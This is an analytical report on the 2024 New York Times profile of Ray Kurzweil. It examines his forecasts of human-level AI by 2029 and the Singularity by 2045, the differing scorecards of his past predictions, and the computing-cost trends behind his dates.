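# The New York Times's 2024 Profile of Ray Kurzweil and the Record of His Forecasts

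## What the profile reported

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer known for predicting when advances in artificial intelligence will happen. On 4 July 2024 the New York Times published a profile of him by the technology reporter Cade Metz, under the headline "Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I."; the NZ Herald syndicated the full text. Metz revisited forecasts that Kurzweil had been making for up to 25 years: that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, that people would merge with it around 2045, and that people would stop dying of old age by the early 2030s. Kurzweil, who was 76, intended to live long enough to see all three.

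### Kurzweil and his books

Kurzweil grew up in Queens, New York, and was programming computers as a teenager, when they still filled rooms. At 17 he went on the CBS show *I've Got a Secret* and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had designed. He then studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as a research field, whom he had written to while in high school. His first big invention was the Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976, a table-top device that scanned printed pages and read them aloud to blind users. Companies he founded later sold speech recognition software and a synthesiser that imitated the piano and other instruments. Google hired him in 2012, and he was still leading a research group there when Metz met him. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, which is working on brain–computer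 interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer.

Forecasting was at first a practical matter for Kurzweil, because an inventor has to guess which parts will be cheap and fast enough by the time a product is ready. He told AI researchers in 2006 that timing is the key to success in invention, according to Chao and Aggarwal's notes on his talk (2006, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*).

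In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated that prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and put the Singularity at around 2045. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out on 25 June 2024, three years later than first planned, and Metz's profile followed nine days later.

### What the terms mean

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" for the event in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function has no defined value, and from physics, where it marks the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor because he thinks people with today's minds cannot picture what comes after, not because he thinks the rate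 of change will become infinite. The term is older than his books. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, writes that it apparently goes back to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge with making it popular.

Kurzweil has not always defined the Singularity so narrowly. In the announcement of a 2006 event, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), he describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". That would be much harder to check in 2045 than a working link between brains and the cloud. He has also used "merge" in more than one sense. In July 2006 he told Wired News, in a passage kept in The Kurzweil Library's *AI Reaches the Golden Years* (2006), that humans and machines formed one civilisation "that's already merged".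 Metz uses the word in the stricter sense of people augmenting their biological brains, and this report does the same from here on.

Human-level AI is AI that matches human intellectual ability. Three weeks before the profile, in Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil described it as a computer that "can do anything a human can do". He ties it to the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Human judges exchange text messages with a machine and some people, without seeing any of them, and can ask anything. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is after a set time. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on their own, stricter rules for a bet.

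Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the test, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it isn't human. He expects that by the time a machine passes, it will be far beyond the best humans in most fields, so "human-level" is a rather misleading name for what he is forecasting.

### From the chart to ChatGPT

Metz opens in a Boston hotel, the Four Seasons, where Kurzweil holds up a sheet of paper with a neon-green line showing how much computing power a dollar has bought over the past 85 years. Kurzweil says this line is why the Singularity is only 20 years off. The version printed in the book has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the figure by ten, so a straight line means that computing power per dollar keeps doubling, about every sixteen months by Kurzweil's reckoning. Metz calls it a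 diagonal line and writes of steady growth, which a reader could easily take to mean growth by the same amount each year. The chart also cannot give a date for machine intelligence without an estimate of how much computing a human mind takes, and Metz reports no such estimate.

Kurzweil has not changed his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Metz writes that Kurzweil made both predictions "around the turn of the century", with the Singularity coming 15 years after human-level AI. Kurzweil's own account is slightly different. He says he made the 2029 prediction in his 1999 book and the 2045 prediction in his 2005 book. When Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, asked whether either might come early, Kurzweil said that human-level AI probably would, but that he was sticking with 2045 for the Singularity.

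The profile then goes back to 1956, when Minsky and a few others met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the workshop that launched AI as a field. They had proposed that ten people spend two months finding out, among other things, how to make machines use language. Metz writes that some of these founders gave computers ten years to defeat the best human chess player and to discover a new theorem in mathematics. The chess forecast, made by Herbert Simon, took about forty years to come true. Metz wrote in 2024 that the world was still waiting for the theorem, but AI systems now prove new theorems, including some that settle questions mathematicians had left open for decades.

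The warning is fair for a man who learned his trade from Minsky, but experts have also expected advances to take longer than they did. Kurzweil cites Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, who said in October 2014 that getting a machine to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. Kurzweil picked that example because it suits him, but together the two stories suggest that people in the field are bad at predicting when advances will come. That doesn't help much in deciding whether Kurzweil's own forecasts are too early or too late.

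Kurzweil repeated his predicted dates in 2006, when AI researchers gathered in Boston for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Metz, "There were polite snickers." The gathering must have been the national conference that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held in Boston from 16 to 20 July (AAAI, 2006). The snickers probably came the day before it opened, when Kurzweil told the association's fellows that they could be confident of an AI able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. Chao and Aggarwal recorded his argument but didn't mention laughter. Kurzweil himself raised the standard objection that exponential growth always runs out, as it did for the rabbits in Australia, and answered that there are limits but "they're not very limiting".

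Kurzweil made the same forecast that week at a separate anniversary conference at Dartmouth, where many disagreed with it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge, another veteran of the 1956 workshop, did not expect it even by then. Kurzweil's date was at least a quarter of a century earlier than either of them expected. Ray Solomonoff, who had also been at the workshop, was closer to Kurzweil's view and thought really smart machines were not far off.

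Metz attributes the change in mood to the neural network, a mathematical system that learns a skill from examples. It can learn to recognize a cat from thousands of photographs of cats. In the older approach, programmers wrote down the rules a human expert would follow. Kurzweil explains that this approach got stuck because rules can interfere with each other in any combination, and *n* rules can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ten rules form 1,023 combinations, any of which could cause a problem, and adding an eleventh rule to fix one raises the total to 2,047. Programmers don't write such rules for a neural network. Instead, training gradually adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its answers stop improving.

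Minsky had dismissed neural networks decades earlier. They began to work in the early 2010s, when researchers at the University of Toronto had the data that people had put on the internet and enough computing power to process it. The technology led to ChatGPT in 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, who led much of the Toronto work and had once dismissed Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, told Metz that it no longer looked so silly.

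This part of the profile supports Kurzweil best, because his case always rested on cheap computing, which is what made the networks work. He was less right about how AI would be developed. In the 2006 talk he called the brain "the ultimate source" of the templates of intelligence and emphasized that brain data was doubling every year. ChatGPT learned from text, and its network only loosely resembles a brain. But Kurzweil also listed ordinary AI research as a source, so he may have misplaced the emphasis rather than been entirely wrong.

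### The sceptics

Early in the article, Metz reports that many sceptics expect AI to run short of electrical power, data, computing capacity and even mathematics, but he names none of them. Kurzweil had already addressed power and computing capacity on Science Friday. He said that energy from the sun and wind doubles every four years and would meet all needs in about ten years, and that computer chips remain very far from their ultimate physical limit. His energy forecast extends another trend line, so it will not persuade anyone who shares the worry of Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher whom Metz quotes later, that such trends do not always continue.

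Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who studies claims about the future of AI, told Metz that people who say AI will solve every problem "are not actually looking at what the causes of those problems are". Her objection would apply even if human-level AI arrived in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, because a problem whose causes more intelligence does not affect would remain. Metz gives her objection one sentence and no example, so it is hard to tell how much of Kurzweil's programme she would reject.

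Some of what he said that summer does fit her description. When Flatow asked whether AI could help solve climate change, Kurzweil talked about how fast clean energy was growing and did not mention what keeps people burning coal. He is more careful in the book, where he writes that the good outcome depends on whether people can meet "scientific, ethical, social, and political challenges", and that human survival is in question if they fail.

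Metz himself expresses the bluntest doubt when he writes that people like Kurzweil "struggle to explain how exactly" human consciousness would merge with a machine. He leaves the judgment of most of the other forecasts to his interviewees.

| Forecast | When Kurzweil first made it | Due | Verdict in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches human intelligence | 1999 | 2029 | Favourable, through Hinton; Metz adds no ruling of his own |
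| The Singularity | 2005, for the 2045 date | Around 2045 | "Not quite as outlandish as it seemed in 2005", but nobody can explain how merging would work |
| People stop dying of ageing | Metz gives no year, only "long" | Early 2030s | None |
| Kurzweil lives to merge with AI and goes on indefinitely | Metz gives no year, only "long" | 2045, when he would be 97 | Open, with a shrinking margin of error |

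The ageing forecast dates back at least to a 2004 health book that Kurzweil wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. It is unclear when he first gave the early 2030s as the date.

### What Metz left out

Metz marks only the 1956 forecasts right or wrong. He doesn't mark Kurzweil's, although by 2024 many of them had passed their dates and both Kurzweil and his critics had published scores for them. In its blurb for the new book, the publisher claims that "dozens" of Kurzweil's long-range predictions have come true, which means little without the number that have not. The profile gives neither number.

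Metz also gives no test for human-level AI. The profile mentions neither the Turing test nor the bet with Kapor. Kurzweil's prediction is first that AI will "match" human intelligence, then that machines will "exceed" it, and near the end of the article that they will be "smarter than humans". A machine might match human intelligence years before it became smarter than humans, or beat every human at chess and mathematics while failing at something a child finds easy. Two readers of the profile could look at the same AI system on the last day of 2029 and disagree about whether Kurzweil had been right.

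Finally, Metz did not report how sure Kurzweil is. Someone who gives 2029 a 55 per cent chance is making a much weaker claim than someone who gives it 95 per cent, and should lose much less credit for a miss. The closest the article comes to a probability is saying that Kurzweil can "probably" reach the Singularity if he lives until medicine outpaces ageing. That leaves out his chance of living that long. If he had a 70 per cent chance of doing so, and then a 70 per cent chance of surviving from there to 2045, his chance of doing both would be 49 per cent.

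## How his earlier forecasts were scored

Most of the tallies that Metz left out concern one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil scored the 2009 forecasts himself, first in a short reply to a critic and then claim by claim in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, so he recruited volunteers to score the same forecasts. He published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and in 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions taken from Wikipedia. These assessments produced widely different results.

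| Who judged | What they judged | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 claims about 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 claims about 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 claims about 2009 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the site Youtopia | The same 172 claims | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 claims about 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |

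To get any of these figures, someone has to split the text into separate claims, decide what each one means and how late it can come true, and choose the judges.

### Splitting the book into claims

Kurzweil has scored his forecasts for 2009 twice, with different results. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, gives Kurzweil's breakdown in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010): 89 entirely correct, 13 that would come true within a few years, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. By counting the first two groups as correct, Kurzweil could claim 102 out of 108, or 94%. By October he was counting 147 claims from the same book, and marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first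 two groups now made up 86%, mostly because he marked 17 claims partially correct instead of 3.

Splitting can also help a forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 cars on long-distance highways would lock onto sensors in the road and drive themselves, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted this as one claim and marked it wrong. Armstrong's list split it into two, and one assessor reported in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* that they had marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim that local roads would stay mostly conventional true. That gave Kurzweil one correct out of two instead of none out of one.

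His own 147 forecasts include other claims that were hard to get wrong. He gets full marks for saying that household robots would not yet be fully accepted, and that there would not yet be a satisfactory way of transmitting touch to the whole body. On the 2019 list, the claim that assessors rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended that claim because many people in 1999 were expecting utopian changes. He may be right, and it is hard to judge in hindsight what was obvious at the time. It is harder to defend the claim that people would fully recognise by 2019 that the brain has many specialised regions, because anatomists had known that for a very long time. More assessors answered "cannot decide" on that claim than on any other.

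Some of the forecasts Kurzweil scores separately overlap. He marks himself correct on four forecasts that small devices would read print to blind people, read electronic documents, help them find their way and take spoken commands. All four verdicts rest largely on a single real success, the K-NFB Reader Mobile, which he was in a position to bring about because his own company made it.

Failures cluster in the same way. The assessors of the 2019 list were unanimous on only five claims, all of which they marked false and all of which were about virtual reality or touch at a distance. If nobody can build a convincing virtual touch, people won't use it for medical examinations or prefer it to a partner who is in the room, so three of the five misses amount to one. The number of independent forecasts is therefore well below 172 or 105, and the percentages are less certain than they look.

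### What a claim means

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers in 2009 would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments. He marks this correct. He defines a personal computer as any device with a processor that serves one person, so an iPod counts. He counts a phone in a shirt pocket or a music player clipped to a blouse as embedded, and one of his examples is a line of jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He takes "commonly" to mean that plenty of computers are worn, not that most are, and cites an estimate that 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009.

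On a strict reading, the forecast was false. On that reading, a personal computer is a general-purpose machine, an embedded one is part of the garment, and a common one is something you would expect to see on people in the street. A phone in a shirt pocket is therefore not embedded. Some of Kurzweil's examples were, such as running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole that adjusted their firmness, but few people wore those and nobody would call them a personal computer. Hardly anyone had a computer in a ring or an earring.

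The strict reading seems better, because the lenient one would have made the forecast true before Kurzweil published it. People were carrying pocket organisers in the mid-1990s, and digital watches had chips long before that. Rennie makes the same argument against a similar claim from 2005, when Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010 by becoming so small. If phones and tablets are enough to make that true, then many people in the audience were already carrying devices that met the forecast. Smartwatches have since made the wristwatch part of the 1999 forecast true on almost any reading, but the part about earrings has not yet come true.

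In his essay, Kurzweil marked as essentially correct his forecast that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, counting the ones inside appliances. He cited an estimate of about 30 per home and added three dozen for a car, which gives a home with one car about 66, but he said many homes come close to 100. He also marked as correct his forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, citing a projection that one type would have 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie used nearly the same figure to show that they were a niche product. Kurzweil marked the forecast that people would produce most text by dictation "partially correct" among his forecasts about computers, but marked nearly the same forecast "wrong" among those about education.

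Rennie complained that Kurzweil's claims are slippery. When Anissimov questioned the forecast of displays built into eyeglasses, Kurzweil relied on his exact wording: he had never said such displays would be common, so a few were enough to make the forecast correct. When a literal reading counted against him, he called it myopic. IEEE Spectrum published Rennie's complaint before he had seen the full essay, and the essay supports it. Rennie went too far in suggesting that most of the predictions are close to unfalsifiable, because Armstrong's assessors gave a verdict nearly nine times out of ten.

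### How late is too late

Kurzweil's main defence is that the book made forecasts for decades, not for years. He adds that his critics say he is out by decades or centuries, so a near miss of a few years supports him. His example is the bet with Kapor. In a film that Kurzweil made, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the money, but implies that his own vision of the future would have been correct.

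His argument is reasonable for the bet. If one person predicts 2029, the other expects it to take centuries, and it happens in 2033, the first was much closer. The argument is a weaker defence of the 2009 forecasts. The passage Rennie quotes from the book begins "It is now 2009", and if a forecast for 2009 could come true at any time up to 2019, nobody could tell it from a forecast for 2019. Rennie also uses Kurzweil's own point about timing and invention against him, arguing that a business that had relied on self-driving cars or speech translation arriving on Kurzweil's schedule could have been in trouble.

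The defence also explains much less than Kurzweil suggests. Only 12 claims are in the "essentially correct" group, and without them his score would still be 78 per cent. Armstrong's assessors also allowed some lateness, as they were told to count a claim as true if it had come true by 2011, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh explain in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). So most of the gap between 86 and 42 per cent must come from how people interpreted the claims and who assessed them.

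For a few claims, a difference of a year or two changes the score. Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2009. The machine he cites as running at the time reached a little over 1. One critic called the forecast "laughably wrong", and a factor of 20 is a big miss. But IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine that was due to start running in 2012, so the forecast would be only about three years early. When something grows exponentially, a large error in the amount can be a small error in the date. The claim passes under Kurzweil's rule but fails under Armstrong's.

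Some readers of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil was basically right but early. He might always be ten years early, in which case his 2019 forecasts would come true in 2029 and his 2029 forecasts in 2039. Or everything might take twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999, in which case his 2019 forecasts would come true in 2039 and his 2029 forecasts in 2059. A 2009 forecast that came true in 2019 fits both patterns. One commenter gave the ten-year delay a 15 per cent chance and the doubling 25 per cent. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern.

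Individual cases support Armstrong. In his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil said that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997. His joking forecast that a company, obviously Microsoft, would be worth a trillion dollars came true in 2019, ten years late. He also expected people in 2009 to get information and make purchases through talking assistants, whose most popular personas would be Maggie, a waitress, and Michelle, a stripper from New Orleans. If ChatGPT counts as the arrival of such assistants, that forecast took 23 years to come true instead of ten. In 2010 he wrote that dictation might plausibly produce most text within ten years, but people still typed most text in 2020.

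Kurzweil's errors may follow a pattern by subject rather than by delay. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who looked at the 2019 forecasts in about 2020, thought that he expected too much change in hardware and biology and did much better on software. There was no sign of chips made of carbon nanotubes. Translation apps usable in ordinary conversation had arrived, but only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extending the methods of the time. This is one person's impression from skimming a list, but if correct, it would make a forecast about AI more credible and one about ageing less so.

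"Right but early" is a weak general defence because, with no limit on lateness, almost any forecast of a possible technology will turn out to be right. Most of these forecasts are about things that continue to exist once they appear, so the score mostly goes up as the years pass.

### The judges

Kurzweil also argues in his defence that critics pick out the misses. He complains that one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as right. This complaint is fair when applied to Anissimov's seven examples and Rennie's article.

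Selective grading is not a problem in Armstrong's assessment, because his nine volunteers could not choose which forecasts to mark. He gave each of them the numbers 1 to 172 in random order and told them to mark the corresponding claims in that order, on a five-point scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. He also told them that a forecast had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not merely impressive in hindsight. Everyone marked at least ten claims, and one volunteer marked all of them. They made 531 judgements in total: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false.

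Volunteers chose "true" in 27 per cent of their judgements. Adding the "weakly true" ones gives the 42 per cent that Armstrong reports (43 if you add before rounding), and leaving out the undecided ones raises that to 48. One volunteer did a third of the work, but averaging by person instead of by judgement changes the result by only about one point. On Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good deeds, volunteers marked 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues give the Youtopia assessment less weight because they had not randomised or blinded it.

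The volunteers could still all be wrong in the same direction. Commenters suggested that ordinary judges don't know how far a new technology has spread, or say "false" for fear of looking gullible. One proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments to see whether they changed their marks. This would be a good test, because his essay gives evidence for every verdict, some of it surprising. But Kurzweil is judging his own reputation, and he resolves most of the doubtful cases in his own favour. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The 2014 paper treats the 42 per cent as support for Kurzweil's model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, but not for his personal judgement, because he seems to learn little from his misses.

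The 2019 forecasts scored worse, with a larger panel of assessors. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned a total of 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them assessed all 105 claims. About 12 per cent of the judgements rated a claim true and another 12 per cent weakly true, while just over half rated it plainly false. Armstrong had told the assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019. This mattered for Kurzweil's forecast that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance, which was false in 2019 but became true a few months later because of a pandemic unrelated to his reasons for the forecast.

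Luu's 7 per cent comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 per cent figure and cited Wikipedia's page of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu found an archived copy of that page and scored the predictions on it. Wikipedia's editors had chosen those predictions and had no reason to include every small claim about cables and keyboards. Luu was also a stricter judge, interested in major predictions that were not obvious, and objected to Kurzweil's habit of "rounding up" facts to fit his theory. The 7 per cent is therefore not a correction of Armstrong's 42, because the two figures measure different things.

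### Compared with whom?

Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance. Commenters who asked what chance would be were told that this was a subjective impression, because the claims are too varied for anyone to work out a base rate. The merit of a 42 per cent score depends on how hard the forecasts were, since it would be poor for predicting sunrises and superb for predicting lottery numbers.

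One way to judge a forecast's difficulty is to see what other people were saying at the time. Kurzweil's admirers often praise his 1990 forecast that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie replies that the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers. In the United States that year, about 40 online services had 750,000 customers in total. Kurzweil correctly predicted that such services would spread when American newspapers were asking whether they ever would, but he wasn't the only one who had thought of the idea.

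Luu's exercise allows a rough comparison because the same judge scored several people. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is ordinary for the profession. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very cautious ones of his own, so hit rate alone is a poor way to rank forecasters.

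The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also scores its own forecasts. Of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partial hits and 20 as misses. That is a success rate of 53 per cent, or 59 per cent with half credit for partial hits. Those forecasts looked only twelve months ahead, so Kurzweil's 42 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead looks respectable by comparison, even allowing for the easy claims in his list.

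Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* still repeats the 86 per cent figure, as a claimed accuracy of "over 85 percent" on 147 predictions, and treats it as a reason to take his forecasts for the 2020s seriously. A better guide would be how many of the same predictions an ordinary reader would have got right in 1999. One of Armstrong's commenters had read the book in high school when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed likely. The commenter promised to look for that copy, but thought they had left it at home when they went to college.

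## Human-level AI by 2029

Nobody can yet grade Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 the way Armstrong's volunteers graded his forecasts for 2009 and 2019, but the calculation behind it is simple enough to check.

### How Kurzweil gets the date

Kurzweil described the calculation on Science Friday. He starts from the chart he showed Metz, which plots calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. He then estimates how many calculations per second a machine would need to do what people can do. By his reckoning, the line reaches that number in 2029.

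A dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second on the best machine of 1939 and 135 billion by 2023. Kurzweil called this a 75-quadrillion-fold gain, although his two figures give about 19 quadrillion. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a factor of four is only two doublings out of about 54.

Kurzweil expects the trend to continue because engineers use each generation of information technology to build the next, which makes the improvement exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is one part of the trend. Kurzweil writes that rough figures for electromechanical machines extend the trend back to the 1880s.

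Kurzweil's figures for recent decades are mostly consistent. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months. Honigmann, who reviewed the book for the Spectator, gives 12 million calculations per second for a dollar in 2005 and 48 billion "today", only a 4,000-fold gain. But 12 million times 11,200 is 134 billion, so Honigmann's 2005 figure agrees with Kurzweil's and his later figure is too low to match.

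The estimate of what a brain can do is much less reliable. Kurzweil said on the radio that he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second". *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) repeats the trillion without a price. The figure is useless for a forecast without one, because a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories reached that speed in 1996, before Kurzweil's book came out. Kurzweil has also used a number ten thousand times higher. According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), he consistently puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

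The table shows how much the choice matters. It starts from Kurzweil's 2023 figure, which comes to 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000.

| Computing needed for $1,000 | Reached if price-performance doubles every 16 months | Reached if it doubles every 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (a trillion per $1,000) | About 2014 | Before 2023 |
| 10¹⁵ (a trillion per dollar) | About 2027 | About 2030 |
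| 10¹⁶ | About 2031 | About 2038 |

Lowering the threshold from 10¹⁶ to 10¹² makes the predicted date about 18 years earlier, which would mean human-level AI is long overdue. Kurzweil probably meant a trillion per dollar, since his chart is per dollar and he said progress was on track. Even so, the calculation gives no reason to choose 2029 over 2027 or 2031.

Estimates of this kind for the brain's computing power come from multiplying a few rough numbers. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, multiplies 86 billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 signals per second. One commenter thought the effective rate was below 10 signals per second. That change alone would make the projected date about six years earlier.

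Kurzweil reasoned differently in 2005. As Fourmilab summarises his book from that year, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a brain around 2020, and machines would pass the Turing test around 2030, once scientists had worked out how the brain is built and copied it. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives the hardware date as 2023. By then, on Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about one seventy-fourth of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had expected, which put the hardware roughly eight years behind schedule. This is partly because in 2005 he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, whereas he now describes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The date stayed at 2029 even though the hardware was late and training on text replaced the plan to copy the brain, so it looks more like a judgement that has held up well than the result of a formula.

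It is also odd to tie the date to what $1,000 buys, because anyone rich enough has had the raw computing power for years. Kurzweil reports that a Google Cloud system could carry out about 26 billion billion operations per second in 2023, 2,600 times his estimate for a brain. People with that much computing power still lacked a way to turn it into intelligence, and cheap computing helps with that only indirectly, by letting researchers try more things.

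### How fast computing gets cheaper

Independent estimates of the doubling time vary widely. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four sets of data and estimates that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. That means it doubled every 14 or 15 months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's rate. Measured from the 1940s, the doubling time is about 18 months for simple instructions and 28 months for arithmetic on decimal numbers. But for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, AI Impacts found a tenfold gain only every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years.

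More recent analyses often give a doubling time of two to three years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that these analyses cover too short a period. Each type of hardware starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, it argues, so a study of graphics chips alone will miss the jump to whatever replaces them. Its own curve has a doubling time of under a year in 2023 and makes computing roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030. A former chip designer replied in the comments that a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. Those figures imply that progress has been slowing, with doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months.

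The meaning of "calculation" also changes over the course of the chart. AI programs work well with low-precision numbers, so chip makers have built chips that process them very quickly. According to the forum post, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 6.5 × 10¹³ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.29 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 is close to the 8-bit figure. Counting 8-bit operations is fair for measuring the computing power available to AI, but it makes the rise since 2005 look steeper than it would at a constant precision.

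Cheaper chips account for only part of AI's recent growth. Honigmann cites research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, for the claim that AI improves by a factor of just over four each year, but Epoch's figure is for the computing power used to train leading models. Doubling every sixteen months gives a factor of about 1.7 a year, so the remaining factor of 2.5 must come mostly from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, which Kurzweil's chart does not show.

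### Whether the line will continue

The NZ Herald text of the profile includes one sentence on Sayash Kapoor's objection that such trends do not always continue. In that brief form, the objection applies to any forecast. Kapoor had made a more specific argument a week earlier in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), written with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan. They pointed out that the smooth curves for larger models measure how well a model predicts the next word, and that nobody can use them to predict which new abilities will appear. New abilities have kept appearing since then, fast enough to make the warning look less urgent.

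Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), relies much less on the trend stopping. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve quickly, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools and some uses need careful testing. Even if they are entirely right, a machine could still pass Kurzweil's test in 2029, since their argument is more about how much would change afterwards.

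In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin gave a concrete version of the standard objection to exponential growth. He wrote that if the trend of the time continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. The industry's plans allowed for perhaps another hundredfold gain. Kurzweil's answer was that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. In the comments, a reader defending Kurzweil counted five such technologies over a century and said he favoured carbon nanotubes as the sixth. Another reader objected that anyone who accepts that there is a limit is only guessing where it lies.

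Kurzweil was closer in that exchange about the size of the gain, which by his data was 11,200-fold rather than a hundredfold, but he was wrong about how it would happen. Nanotube computers never arrived, and the 2023 machines on his chart still use integrated circuits, which engineers improved far beyond the plans of 2005 and adapted to AI. The two decades since then are therefore weak evidence that a new technology will emerge when integrated circuits reach their limits, because they have not yet needed replacing.

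Quiggin's second worry, which has held up better, was that some problems are like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and computers clearly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to infer intelligence directly from Kurzweil's chart. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast of human-level AI, because the human level is fixed and steady gains can reach it, as they did when computers overtook every human chess player.

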